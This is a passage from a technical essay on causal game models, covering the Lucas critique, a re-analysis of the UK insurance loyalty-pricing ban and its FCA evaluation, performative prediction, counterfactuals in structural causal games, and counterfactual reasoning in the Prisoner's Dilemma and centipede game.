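The prediction can also have the wrong sign. In the earlier case where only a quarter of workers are hard-working, the firm hires 2/5 of graduates and nobody else. Three-quarters of workers go to university, so 30% have jobs. Based on the data, we would expect sending everyone to university to raise employment to 40%, but a public mandate lowers it to 0.

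A small trial can also mislead, even if everybody knows about it. In the case where half of workers are hard-working, the state might put 1% of workers in a public lottery and let the rest choose. The firm can't tell who was in the lottery. Slightly more of the hard workers outside it go to university, so the firm stays indifferent about hiring non-graduates and still hires 4/5 of them. The trial gives an effect of 1/5. This equilibrium survives until the lottery covers more than two-thirds of all workers, but the effect is 0 when the lottery covers everyone.

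Lucas doubted that anyone could predict the effect of a policy that people don't understand. A causal game can predict the effect of a secret lottery by holding the firm's rule fixed. The prediction applies only while the lottery stays secret, and a firm that kept meeting lazy graduates would soon become suspicious.

### A ban on charging loyal customers more

Hammond and colleagues apply these ideas to home insurance in the UK. Insurers there used to attract new customers with low prices and then charge them more when they renewed. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), proposed to stop this. It expected fewer customers to switch insurers, those who did to pay more, renewing customers to pay less, and customers to be better off on average.

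The model has two insurance firms and a customer who already has a policy with one of them. Each firm knows whether the customer is its own and sets a price in whole pounds. The customer then stays, switches or goes without insurance. Most of the numbers come from market data for 2013 to 2018. A policy costs a firm £206 to supply and is worth £296 to the customer. "Savvy" customers, 72% of the total, can switch at a cost of £38, and the other 28% are "inert" and never switch. Firm one is assumed to have 60% of the customers.

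The ban requires each firm to charge everyone the same price. In the diagram, it removes the arrows from the customer's current firm to the two prices. Firms know about the ban when they set their prices, so it is a pre-policy intervention. Hammond and colleagues also consider a second remedy, which combines the ban with free switching. They allow only equilibria without randomisation, and report these results:

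| | Before | Ban | Ban and free switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for new customers | £206 | £288 at firm one, £250 at firm two | £224 |
| Price for renewing customers | £244 | £288 at firm one, £250 at firm two | £224 |
| Customer's average benefit, after price and switching cost | £52 | about £23 | £72 |

Savvy customers are often indifferent between switching and staying, so several switching rates are possible. Treating all the outcomes as equally likely, Hammond and colleagues find that the ban lowers the rate from 36% to 21.6% and that switchers pay more, both as the FCA expected. But renewing customers also pay more, and the average customer loses about £29. If switching is also made free, the average customer gains £20.

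### Are the predicted prices an equilibrium?

The prices of £288 and £250 are not an equilibrium. Firm one's savvy customers are indifferent between the firms, because £250 plus the £38 cost of switching comes to £288. If they leave, firm one keeps only its inert customers, who are 16.8% of the market, and makes £82 on each, or £13.78 per customer in the whole market. It could keep all its customers and make 0.6 × £81 = £48.60 by cutting its price to £287. If they stay, firm two makes 0.4 × £44 = £17.60, but it could raise its price to £296 without losing anyone and make £36.

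No other pair of fixed prices is an equilibrium either. If no customers switch, the cheaper firm can raise its price without losing any, which pushes both prices up to about £296. Firm two can then raise its profit from £36 to £42.43 by cutting its price to £257 and taking firm one's savvy customers. If some customers switch, the firm that loses them does better by cutting its price to keep them. So if firms don't randomise, the game after the ban has no rational outcome.

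If firms can randomise over prices, there is an equilibrium, and the ban still harms customers. Firm two never charges less than its cost of £206, so firm one can keep all its customers by charging £243, which guarantees it £22.20 per customer in the market. Firm one never charges less than £231, because it would then make less than £22.20 even if it won every savvy customer. So firm two can safely charge £268, which sets a minimum for its own price. Repeating the argument shows that firm one never charges less than £261 and firm two never less than £249. Everyone therefore pays more than the £244 that renewing customers paid before the ban, and the average customer loses at least £12.

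In equilibrium, the ban raises the switching rate instead of lowering it. Before the ban, if a firm's savvy customers left at £244, it would keep only the inert 28% and make £10.64 per existing customer. By charging £243, it could keep them all and make £37 per customer. So nobody switches before the ban, and the rate can't fall. After the ban, random prices sometimes differ by enough to make switching worthwhile.

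The second remedy has the same problem. If both firms charge £224 and savvy customers stay where they are, firm one makes £10.80. If it cut its price to £223, it would win firm two's savvy customers and make £15.10. At least one firm gains from a price cut regardless of how the savvy customers choose between equal prices.

We can work out the equilibrium with random prices here if we assume that inert customers still never switch and allow prices that aren't whole pounds. Firm one can always charge £296 and sell only to its inert customers, for a profit of £15.12. At £223 it would make about the same by winning every savvy customer, so it never charges less. Firm two can therefore win all the savvy customers by charging just under £223, which gives it £14.17. These are the two firms' equilibrium profits, and they add up to £29.29 per customer. The average customer pays about £235 and gains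 £9 from the remedy, less than half of the reported £20. Savvy customers pay £232 on average. Inert customers, whom the regulator most wanted to help, pay £243 on average, only £1 less than before.

The model's main conclusions thus hold up: the ban alone harms customers, and adding free switching makes them better off on average. However, the sizes of both effects and the model's conclusion about switching do not hold up.

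### What happened after the ban

The ban took effect in January 2022, for both home and motor insurance. It came with rules that made it easier to cancel automatic renewal, so the real package lies somewhere between the model's two remedies. FCA economists later studied its effects using a sample of about a tenth of the policies sold by 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers. Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, report these average home insurance prices:

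| | 2019 to 2021 | 2022 to early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New customers | £176.64 | £222.36 |
| Existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Difference | £95.38 | £49.17 |

New customers paid more, as both the FCA and the model predicted. Existing customers paid about the same, although the claims insurers expected to pay rose by 49%, partly because of inflation. This result is closer to what the FCA had hoped for than to the model, in which the ban alone makes renewal more expensive. The share of home customers who left their insurer fell slightly, from 26% to 25%. It rose among recent customers and fell among long-standing ones.

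To separate the ban's effect from inflation, Chan and colleagues compared groups of policies by how steeply profit margins had risen the longer a customer stayed. The ban should have had the most effect on the groups with the steepest rises. They found no significant effect on home insurance prices. Motor insurance prices fell by £6.63 per policy, with a range from £0.68 to £12.59. This implies savings of about £1.6 billion over ten years, compared with the £2.5 billion the FCA had forecast for motor insurance.

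These figures are hard to compare with the model's predictions. The comparison uses the least affected groups to estimate what would have happened without the ban, but the insurers serving those groups were competing with the others, so the ban could have changed their prices too. Because the comparison measures only how much more prices changed in some parts of the market than in others, it cannot detect a change common to the whole market. For example, it would miss the rise if an insurer that had never raised prices for loyal customers increased all its prices because its rivals no longer offered cheap deals. Finding no effect on home prices is therefore weak evidence against the model's prediction that the ban alone would raise them.

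The model also leaves out some of the ways insurers could respond to the ban. Chan and colleagues describe "brand cycling", where a firm launches a cheap brand, raises its prices once it has enough customers, and then starts again with another. A firm can also relabel its current product as premium and sell a basic version to new customers. One price comparison site found that the number of "essentials" car policies, which cost less and cover less, almost tripled after the ban.

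Chan and colleagues found no reduction in the features included in the policies they sampled, but a quarter of the firms in their sample sold no essentials policies. They add that households may have wanted cheaper insurance because living costs were rising. The consumer group Fairer Finance called it strange that the FCA had distanced itself from the idea that its rules sped up the decline in cover. A causal game could represent firms reducing cover in response to the rules if cover were one of their decisions. If price were their only decision, the model would predict no change in quality, even if it were solved correctly.

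### Estimating effects on people who adapt

One way to deal with Lucas's problem is to estimate what agents want and then solve the game again under the new policy. Economists call this structural estimation. In the job market equilibrium where some workers study, a hard worker is indifferent about studying even though a degree adds 1/5 to the chance of getting a job. An analyst can infer that this worker dislikes studying a fifth as much as they value the job. A third of non-graduates are hard-working. The firm hires some non-graduates and rejects others, so it must be indifferent about hiring an applicant with a 1/3 chance of being hard-working. Under a public lottery, every applicant has a 1/2 chance of being hard-working, so the firm would hire them all.

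The analyst has correctly predicted an effect of 0 from data in which the effect was always 1/5. But the method assumes that the firm chooses a best response. If the firm hires 4/5 of non-graduates out of habit, the analyst can't infer its payoffs from its hiring, and it may keep hiring the same way after the lottery begins.

A less ambitious approach is to keep an existing model and change only the expectations in it. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* proposed a method for this and applied it to two models of the US economy to simulate different constant rates of money growth. This corrects the mistake in the Phillips curve example but leaves unchanged any other equation with a decision rule hidden in it.

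Adaptation also takes time, so a short experiment may measure only the beginning of it. Suppose that after a lottery starts, 30% of the firms that haven't heard of it find out each year. The average effect of a degree then falls from 0.20 at first to 0.14 after a year and 0.03 after five. *Long-term Causal Effects via Behavioral Game Theory* (Toulis and Parkes, 2016) estimates the long-term effects of such a process by combining a model of how agents with different styles of reasoning act with a model of how the mix of styles changes over time. It fits both models to data from an experiment. The result depends on the second model continuing to hold after the experiment ends.

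Computer scientists study a similar problem called strategic classification, in which a bank or employer publishes a rule for scoring people, who then change their behaviour to score better. Some changes improve the quality that the rule is meant to detect, while others are gaming, which raises the score without improving that quality. In the job market game, going to university is gaming, because it doesn't affect temperament. If university made some lazy workers hard-working, a rule that favoured graduates could be good for the firm even if everyone responded to it.

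To tell the two apart, the firm needs to know how university affects people. It can't learn this from its records, because in the equilibrium where some workers study, all graduates are hard-working, whether university made them so or they already were. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) proves that any method for designing rules that reliably encourage improvement must also solve a causal inference problem.

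Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, consider any predictive model that changes the data it is trying to predict. Let D(θ) be the distribution of the data once a model with parameters θ is in use. They distinguish two goals:

- A model θ* is stable if it has the lowest expected error of any model on data from D(θ*).
- A model θ is optimal if its expected error on data from its own distribution, D(θ), is as low as possible.

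Retraining on the latest data can lead to a stable model. Suppose an app predicts that a road will take θ minutes, some drivers avoid it as a result, and the journey takes 60 − θ/2 minutes. If the app first predicts 60 and then always predicts the last actual time, its predictions are 60, 30, 45 and 37.5, approaching 40. If drivers react more strongly, so that the time is 100 − 1.5θ, a prediction of 40 is still stable, but an app that starts at 42 goes on to predict 37, 44.5 and 33.25, moving further from 40 each time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data depend weakly enough on the model and the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved.

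A stable model can be far from optimal. Suppose the firm in the job market hires only graduates. Everyone then studies, and the firm never sees a non-graduate, so it gets no data that would lead it to change the rule. The rule is therefore stable, but it earns the firm only 1/2. As we saw, the firm could earn close to 9/10 by committing to hire some non-graduates too. Retraining won't lead it to that policy, because all the non-graduates would then be lazy, and after retraining on the latest data, the firm would stop hiring them.

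### How much do estimated relations shift?

Lucas's examples show that the shifts could be large, but they are calculations from simple models. His evidence that real relations shift is indirect. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations, adjusted them after a run of errors and made little use of data from before 1947. They would probably not have done this if the relations had been stable. But Lucas acknowledges that changes in technology can also make estimated relations drift.

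Many Keynesian economists accepted the logic of the critique but doubted its importance. They looked for changes in behaviour after policy changes, and generally concluded that something else explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s. Such tests may be too weak to settle the matter. *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (Lindé, 2001) simulated an economy in which policy changes altered people's behaviour, and found that a standard test was unlikely to detect this in samples of realistic size.

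Models built to escape the Lucas critique have not always proved more stable. Estrella and Fuhrer (2003), in *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models*, found that some models with forward-looking households and firms were less stable across changes in US monetary policy than simpler models based on past data. This doesn't refute Lucas, since a model can include expectations and still get them wrong. But an analyst who replaces an estimated relation with a theory of how people respond may be exchanging a small error for a larger one.

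A more theoretical objection applies Lucas's critique to his own method. Lucas compares policy rules as if the government could pick any of them, while everyone else's choices depend on their circumstances. But governments also have reasons for their choices, and people may understand those reasons. Grossman reports this objection, made by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*. He responds by separating counterfactuals from forecasts and by modelling the government's choice of policy too.

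A causal game can predict the effect of a policy when people adapt to it by making the government an agent. Suppose the state holds a university lottery only when it has found that most workers are lazy, and the firm knows this. If an outsider imposed the lottery, the firm would still think that half of workers were hard-working and would hire everyone. But the firm would infer that most workers were lazy if the state chose the lottery itself, and might then hire nobody.

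## What would have happened: counterfactuals in a structural causal game

In policy evaluation, we predict how a change would affect workers in general. A counterfactual question concerns a case where we already know part of what happened, such as whether a worker who skipped university would have been better off going. To answer it in an ordinary causal model, we use the evidence to update our beliefs about the background conditions (abduction), make the change (action) and run the altered model (prediction).

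In a game, these steps leave two questions open. If an agent chose at random, we have to decide whether the random outcome would have been the same in the imagined world. If the game has several equilibria, we also have to decide whether the one the agents were playing is evidence about the one they would have played instead.

### What stays fixed when an agent randomises

Suppose a firm hires half of all graduates and half of all non-graduates, using fair coins. It rejects an applicant who has no degree, and we ask whether it would have hired the same applicant with one. The answer depends on how the firm uses its coins:

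| How the firm decides | Chance that it would have hired this applicant with a degree |
|---|---|
| One coin: it hires anyone on heads | 0 |
| One coin: it hires graduates on heads and non-graduates on tails | 1 |
| Two coins, one for graduates and one for non-graduates | 1/2 |

In the first case, the coin must have landed tails, so a graduate would have been rejected too. In the second, it must have landed heads, so a graduate would have got the job. All three firms hire at the same rates and earn the same expected payoff, so we can't distinguish them using hiring records or assumptions about the firm's rationality.

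Hammond and colleagues choose the two-coin version when nothing is known about how the agent randomises. They assume independence in two respects:

- An agent's random choice after one observation tells us nothing about what it would have chosen after another.
- An agent's random choice under one decision rule tells us nothing about what it would have chosen under another.

To build these assumptions into the game, they make the exogenous variable behind each decision a very large collection of random draws. We can picture it as a cabinet of sealed envelopes, with a drawer for every decision rule the agent might adopt. Each drawer has an envelope for every observation, and each envelope contains an action. The agent's rule determines the drawer, its observation determines the envelope, and the agent takes the action inside. If E(π, o) is the action in the envelope for rule π and observation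 o, then

P(E(π, o) = d) = π(d | o)

and all the draws are independent. The cabinet has infinitely many drawers, because a firm can hire with any probability between 0 and 1.

With this construction, each random decision rule corresponds to exactly one deterministic function of the observation and the exogenous variable. Averaging over the exogenous variable gives back the original probabilities, so the game keeps its equilibria. Hammond and colleagues also considered letting each agent choose the distribution of its exogenous variable as well as the function. They decided against this because it would change what a decision rule is and would allow interventions on the causes of random variables, which structural causal models rule out.

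If an agent follows the same rule and sees the same information in the actual and counterfactual worlds, its random draw is also the same, so it acts the same way. Take the job market equilibrium in which some workers study, and suppose the firm hires a hard-working worker without a degree. If this worker had been lazy, they would still have skipped university. The firm would have seen the same application and had the same random draw, so it would certainly have hired them. The procedure for game trees described earlier would instead redraw the firm's choice and give a 4/5 probability of hiring.

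The second assumption can give odd results. Suppose a firm hires 50% of applicants, and we ask how likely it is that a successful applicant would still have been hired under a policy of hiring 51%. The assumption makes the new policy's random draw independent of the old one's, so the answer is 51%. But if the firm draws a random number from 1 to 100 for each applicant and hires those at or below a limit, raising the limit from 50 to 51 keeps everyone who was already hired, and the answer is 100%. Hammond and colleagues point out that many other constructions would fit the same decision rules. A modeller who knows how the agent randomises should use that knowledge instead.

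### Which policies carry over

If agents don't know about the change, their policies are the same in both worlds. The second difficulty therefore arises only for pre-policy changes, to which agents can adapt. Hammond and colleagues describe two ways to handle it. The "simplicity principle" recomputes every policy without using the ones agents actually followed. The "closest possible world principle" keeps every policy that the change could not have affected.

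A small game shows how they can disagree. In the earlier coordination game, two players each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. We add a spectator who bets on the first player's choice without seeing it, and gets 1 for being right and 0 for being wrong. The bet doesn't affect the players' payoffs. Suppose both players choose A, and the spectator bets on A and wins. What would the spectator have got if their policy had been to bet on B?

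First we work out which equilibrium the players were in. The spectator would have bet on B if the players' policy was to choose B, and also if they were randomising, because each player then chooses B with probability 2/3. Since the spectator bet on A, both players' policy must have been to choose A.

Under the closest possible world principle, the players keep this policy, because nothing they care about has changed. The spectator loses and gets 0. Under the simplicity principle, we solve the players' game again and find all three of its equilibria:

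| Players' policies in the imagined world | Spectator's expected payoff from betting on B |
|---|---|
| Both choose A | 0 |
| Both choose B | 1 |
| Both randomise | 2/3 |

The simplicity principle thus allows that the players might have played differently if the bet had been different, even though the bet has no influence on them. The closest possible world principle is clearly better for this game.

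It is harder to apply in general, because we have to work out which policies a change could have affected. An arrow from one mechanism to another isn't enough to show this, since an agent's best responses may turn out to be the same after the change. Hammond and colleagues give an algorithm:

1. Keep every decision rule that the intervention neither sets nor reaches through a chain of arrows.
2. Sort the decision rules into groups whose members depend on each other, and go through the groups in causal order.
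3. For each group not already kept, compare its rational responses in the actual world with those in the imagined world, given the rules kept so far.
4. Keep the group's rules if the two sets of responses are identical, and otherwise recompute them.

This test requires the sets of equilibria before and after the change to be identical, so the answer can depend on an equilibrium that nobody was playing. Suppose we know that both players' policy is to choose A, and we ask what would have happened if a public raise had increased the payoff for both choosing B from 1 to 1.5. Without randomisation, the game has the same two equilibria before and after the raise, so the players keep choosing A. If we include the equilibrium in which both randomise, the probability of A in it changes from 1/3 to 3/7. The sets then differ, so we have to recompute both policies, and the players might now choose B.

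Keeping a policy can also be a mistake. In the earlier model of a large population whose members gradually switch to whichever choice has the higher payoff, suppose 40% choose A at the start. Everyone ends up at A without the raise and at B with it. So if we see everyone choosing A and ask what would have happened with the raise in place from the start, the answer should be B. But a test that considers only the equilibria without randomisation would keep everyone at A, because the same two exist with and without the raise, and the set of equilibria doesn't show how people came to play one of them.

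Hammond and colleagues use the simplicity principle in their examples. It requires less work, and it resembles how earlier researchers handled counterfactuals in causal models with loops.

### The definition

We can now state what counts as an answer. Let z be the evidence, I the intervention and x the result we are asking about. We consider pairs of policy profiles, π for the actual world and π′ for the imagined one, that meet three conditions:

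- π is a rational outcome of the original game and gives the evidence a positive probability.
- π′ is a rational outcome of the game after the intervention.
- π and π′ agree on every decision rule that we have decided to keep.

Write R(I | z) for the set of these pairs and e for the values of the exogenous variables. The answer is the set

{ ∫ P(x | do(I), e) under π′ · P(e | z) under π de, for every (π, π′) in R(I | z) }

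The evidence comes from the actual world, so we use the actual policies to update the distribution over the exogenous variables. We then use this updated distribution and the imagined policies to work out what would have happened. If the intervention adds new randomness, such as a lottery that never took place, we also average over its possible results, because the evidence has no bearing on them.

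For a post-policy intervention, we keep all the decision rules, so π′ = π. Under the simplicity principle, we keep none of them, and any π can be paired with any π′.

The set of equilibria that fit the evidence can also be empty. In the job market, the firm never turns away a graduate in any equilibrium where graduates exist. If we observe a rejected graduate, we therefore can't use the model to work out what would have happened to this worker without a degree. To get an answer, we would need a weaker rationality relation that allows the firm to make mistakes.

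### If a worker who skipped university had gone

Suppose a worker didn't go to university, and we ask what their expected payoff would have been if they had gone, without the firm knowing of any change to the game. This is a post-policy question. The fact that the worker didn't go rules out the equilibria in which everybody goes to university, which leaves two families of equilibria.

If nobody studies, we learn nothing about the worker's temperament from their skipping university, so they are hard-working with probability 1/2. Their expected payoff would therefore have been the same as under the secret mandate, from −3/2 to 7/2 depending on how likely the firm was to hire a graduate.

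If some workers study, a third of non-graduates are hard-working, as we worked out earlier. The firm hires every graduate, and the expected payoff would have been

5 − (⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 2) = 10/3

| Equilibrium | Chance that this worker is hard-working | Expected payoff without university | Expected payoff if they had gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody studies | 1/2 | 5 | −3/2 to 7/2 |
| Some study | 1/3 | 4 | 10/3 |

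Hammond and colleagues give 7/2 as the only answer in both the preprint and the journal version, and Fox repeats it in his thesis. But 7/2 is correct only if nobody studies and the firm would have hired every graduate. In the equilibrium where some workers study, 7/2 is the payoff from sending an average worker to university, but a worker who chose not to go is more likely than average to be lazy.

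Although the range is wide, the worker should not regret staying away, because going would have lowered the expected payoff by 2/3 if some workers study and by at least 3/2 if nobody does.

If we also know that the firm rejected this worker, we can narrow the answer to a single number. When nobody studies, the firm hires every non-graduate, so this worker must have been in the equilibrium where some workers study. We learn nothing more about the worker's temperament from the rejection, because the firm saw only that the worker had no degree. With a degree, the firm would certainly have hired the worker, whose expected payoff would have been 10/3 instead of 0.

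We can answer Fox's question about a lazy worker in the same way. If such a worker had gone to university, the firm would certainly have hired them in the equilibrium where some workers study. In the equilibria where nobody studies, the firm would have hired them with whatever probability it planned for graduates, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

### If the worker's policy had been different

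Now suppose the worker's policy was never to go to university. We ask what would have happened if the policy had been always to go and the firm had adapted to it. This is a pre-policy question, so we replace the worker's decision rule and let the firm respond. The firm hires everyone, as it did under the announced mandate, so the worker's expected payoff is 7/2 instead of the 5 they actually got.

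Both principles give this answer. The firm's best responses to "never go" are to hire every non-graduate and treat graduates in any way it likes, while its best responses to "always go" are to hire every graduate and treat non-graduates in any way it likes. The change affects the firm's rule, so we recompute it even under the closest possible world principle.

Hammond and colleagues say the rational outcomes here are the same as in the equilibria where everybody studies, but there is a small difference. In those equilibria the firm can hire at most 3/5 of non-graduates, because otherwise lazy workers would stop studying. Once we impose the worker's policy, this limit disappears. The payoff is still 7/2, because there are no non-graduates to hire.

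### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid has argued against using counterfactuals since his paper *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000). He distinguishes them from hypotheticals, such as whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin, which trials can help answer. An example of a counterfactual question is whether a headache that went away after I took an aspirin would have done so without it. Nobody can observe the same headache both with and without the aspirin. In an interview, *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he says that people who think they have answered such a question are "just getting out some arbitrary assumptions" that they put in.

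Dawid's alternative is the decision-theoretic approach in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020). When Pearl complained that this approach was just statistical prediction, Dawid largely agreed, describing it as forecasting what would happen under a hypothetical action. A causal game is enough for that purpose, without the extra functions of a structural causal game.

The firm with the coins clearly illustrates his worry. No hiring data can distinguish the functions that give the answers 0, 1 and 1/2, and Hammond and colleagues get 1/2 only because they assume independence.

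Structural causal games rest on another assumption of this kind, that the exogenous variables of different nodes are independent. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023), a comment on Dawid's work, calls this assumption untestable and says that most purposes don't require it. The assumption does let researchers calculate effects that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could reveal. For example, separating the effect a degree has through hiring from the rest of its effect generally requires an assumption like this, unless the payoff functions are simple enough.

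Not every counterfactual has this problem, however. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) replies to Dawid that we need counterfactual analysis to find out which questions data can answer and what further assumptions the others require. One of its examples is the effect of a treatment on people who didn't receive it, which is what we calculated for the worker who skipped university. Suppose the job market is in the equilibrium where some study. A secret trial that sends randomly chosen workers to university would find an average payoff of 7/2. Ordinary records would show that 1/4 of workers choose to go and get 4 on average. If u is what the others would have got by going, then

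7/2 = ¼ × 4 + ¾ × u, so u = 10/3

This matches the earlier answer and needs no assumption about how the firm or the worker randomises. It does require that the trial and the records come from the same equilibrium and that the firm does not find out about the trial.

Data may still limit the range of possible answers when they don't determine a single one. Suppose a firm hires 90% of graduates and 80% of otherwise identical non-graduates, and it rejects an applicant without a degree. Between 10% and 20% of applicants must be people it would hire only with a degree; the upper limit is 20% because it rejects only that share of non-graduates. The probability that a degree would have got this applicant the job is therefore between 1/2 and 1. The independence assumption gives 9/10. Reporting the range would avoid Dawid's charge of arbitrariness, and it would fit the framework, which already gives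 sets of answers when there are several equilibria.

*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* adds that data are enough to answer every counterfactual question about a linear model. This is less useful for games, where a small change in the share of hard workers can make the firm switch from rejecting everyone to hiring everyone.

Dawid's objection is weaker when the agent is a computer program, such as the automated hiring system in Hammond and colleagues' version of the job market. We can run the program again with the same random numbers but a different degree and see whether it hires the applicant, so the function is a fact about the program. That function may conflict with the independence assumption, for instance if the program compares one random number with a different threshold for each group.

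*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) builds on some of Dawid's objections to Pearl's account of counterfactuals to develop a different account of what counterfactual statements mean.

Researchers also disagree about whether counterfactuals should influence decisions. Dawid and Senn argued in 2023 that decision-makers should not use them, and called the approach "dangerously misguided". *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) responds with axioms under which decisions that use counterfactuals are coherent, and argues that statisticians shouldn't dictate what decision-makers value. A doctor might, for example, consider it worse to harm a patient who would have recovered untreated than to fail to cure one who would have stayed ill.

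The axioms show that such a preference is consistent, but the doctor may still be unable to act on it. This doctor would prefer a drug that does nothing to one that cures half the patients and harms the other half. As we saw earlier, though, the two drugs can give the same results in every trial.

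## What a rational player assumes about its own deviations

Players have to answer counterfactual questions too. A choice is rational only if the player could not have expected to do better by choosing something else, and in a game that depends on what the others would then have done. Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows how much turns on this, using these payoffs:

| Alice, Bob | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
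|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Alice defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Alice believes that Bob will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. She expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she cooperates. If a rational choice is simply the best one given a player's preferences and beliefs, hers is rational, and anyone who disagrees has to find fault with her beliefs.

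### Aumann's states and Board's theorem

The usual objection to Alice's reasoning comes from how game theorists model beliefs. In 1987 Robert Aumann proposed a model made up of possible states of the world. Each state specifies what every player chooses, including the player doing the reasoning, and which states each player considers possible. Players know their own choices, so if Alice cooperates, she cooperates in every state she considers possible. The model therefore doesn't specify what she thinks would happen if she defected.

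Aumann's definition of rationality fills this gap by keeping her beliefs about Bob fixed. Let P(w) be the probability she gives to state w. Her choice a is rational if, for every alternative a′,

Σ P(w) · u(a, Bob's choice at w) ≥ Σ P(w) · u(a′, Bob's choice at w)

If she thinks Bob cooperates with probability q, cooperating gives her 2q and defecting gives 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. Defecting is better by 1 whatever q is, so on this definition she can never rationally cooperate.

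Oliver Board made the missing counterfactual explicit in 2006. As Bonanno describes it, Board's model adds a function f, where f(w, a′) is the state closest to w in which Alice chooses a′. A choice is "causally rational" if

Σ P(w) · u(a, Bob's choice at w) ≥ Σ P(w) · u(a′, Bob's choice at f(w, a′))

Bob's choice may now differ between the two sides. Board proved that causal rationality coincides with Aumann's notion exactly when players believe that the others' choices would stay the same if they chose differently. Without that condition, Alice can be causally rational and cooperate, even if her belief about Bob is false. In an example of Bonanno's, a player cooperates because she thinks the other player would defect if she defected. In fact, he would have kept cooperating, and she would have got a payoff of 3.

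Her mistake doesn't make her irrational. If somebody has swapped the labels on two taps, a person who wants hot water acts sensibly by turning the one marked "hot", even though she gets cold water. Conversely, Alice may be playing against a computer that copies her choice. If she doesn't know this and expects it to defect whatever she does, she is rational to defect.

We can also describe such beliefs without mentioning causes, as a plan for revising beliefs that specifies what Alice would believe about Bob on the supposition that she defects. Bonanno argues that for games with simultaneous moves the two descriptions are essentially equivalent, and that neither logically requires independence. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996), agrees that players in such games cannot influence each other's choices, but points out that a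 third player may still treat one player's choice as evidence about another's. In Aumann's example, two players went to the same business school, and someone who doesn't know what the school teaches may still expect them to act alike.

Bonanno also has a way to avoid the counterfactual. Several philosophers hold that people cannot deliberate about a choice if they already know what they will choose. We can therefore model Alice's beliefs before she decides, when both options are open and she thinks "if I cooperate, this will happen, and if I defect, that will". We then judge her choice against those beliefs, so we don't have to ask what she would believe if she did something she knows she won't do. This approach leaves open whether Bob's action may differ between her two conditionals, which is what the dispute over cooperation is about.

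### When a change of mind may show

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) gives an ordinary reason why one player's deviation might change the other player's action. Two firms are each considering suing the other. A firm gains 1 by suing and loses 10 if it is sued. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak to the other firm. If a firm expects the other not to sue unless it learns of a planned lawsuit, then suing has an expected payoff of 1 − 10ε, where ε is the chance of a leak. Neither firm has a reason to sue if that chance is above 1/10.

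The same calculation works for Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice intends to cooperate and is sure that Bob does too. She believes that if she switched to defecting, he would notice with probability p and defect as well. Cooperating gives her 2, and defecting gives

3(1 − p) + 1 × p = 3 − 2p

Cooperating is therefore rational if p is at least 1/2. If she thinks Bob intends to cooperate only with probability β, the condition becomes pβ ≥ 1/2. This is a case of a general result in *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014).

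| Chance that Bob intends to cooperate | Chance of detection needed for Alice to cooperate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.8 | 0.625 |
| 0.6 | 0.833 |
| Below 0.5 | Cooperating is never rational |

Defecting can remain rational even when p is high. If Alice intends to defect and expects Bob to defect, she gets 1. Switching to cooperation would give her 0 unless Bob noticed and cooperated too. The possibility of detection makes cooperation reasonable for some players, but defecting can be reasonable too.

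Halpern and Pass work out which choices remain possible if players may hold any beliefs about how others would react to a switch. They assume only that each player is rational, believes the others would stay rational even if that player switched, and so on. A choice is then ruled out only if its best possible payoff is below the worst possible payoff of some alternative. Defection passes this test, and so does cooperation, because its best payoff is 2 and the worst payoff from defecting is 1.

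Some games still have a single answer. Suppose two players each name a whole number from 1 to 10. Both get the smaller number, and whoever named the larger one gets an extra 1/2. Naming 1 gives a player at most 1, and naming any other number gives at least 1.5, so neither player names 1. Once 1 is ruled out, naming 2 gives at most 2 and naming anything higher gives at least 2.5, so 2 is ruled out as well. The same argument then rules out each remaining number below 10.

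Capraro and Halpern use detection to explain why people cooperate in experiments. Their condition fits the finding that cooperation becomes more common as its benefit rises and its cost falls. People who cared about each other would show the same pattern, but Capraro and Halpern list similar regularities from three other games and argue that most rival theories fail to predict all of them. These experiments are usually anonymous and run over computers, however, so nobody can see a change of mind. Capraro and Halpern reply that players bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, where those beliefs are arguably out of place. A more direct test would be to ask players how likely they think detection is.

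### Points that rational play never reaches

When players take turns, they can see each other's deviations, and the question becomes what they would make of them. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, studies a family of games in which two players alternately decide whether to stop. Here is the version with four moves:

| How the game ends | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
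| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Alice stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody stops | 6 | 5 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end. Bob would stop at move 4, because a payoff of 6 is better than 5. Alice would therefore stop at move 3, Bob at move 2 and Alice at move 1, although both would be better off if they got to move 3.

Alice stops at move 1 because of what Bob would do at move 2. This is puzzling because Bob gets to move 2 only if Alice continues at move 1, which, according to the argument, a rational player doesn't do. Bob might then doubt that she will stop at move 3. If he thinks she will continue with probability q, his expected payoff from continuing is 6q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 3q, which is better than stopping if q is above 1/3. An Alice who expected this reaction would do well to continue at move 1 and stop at move 3.

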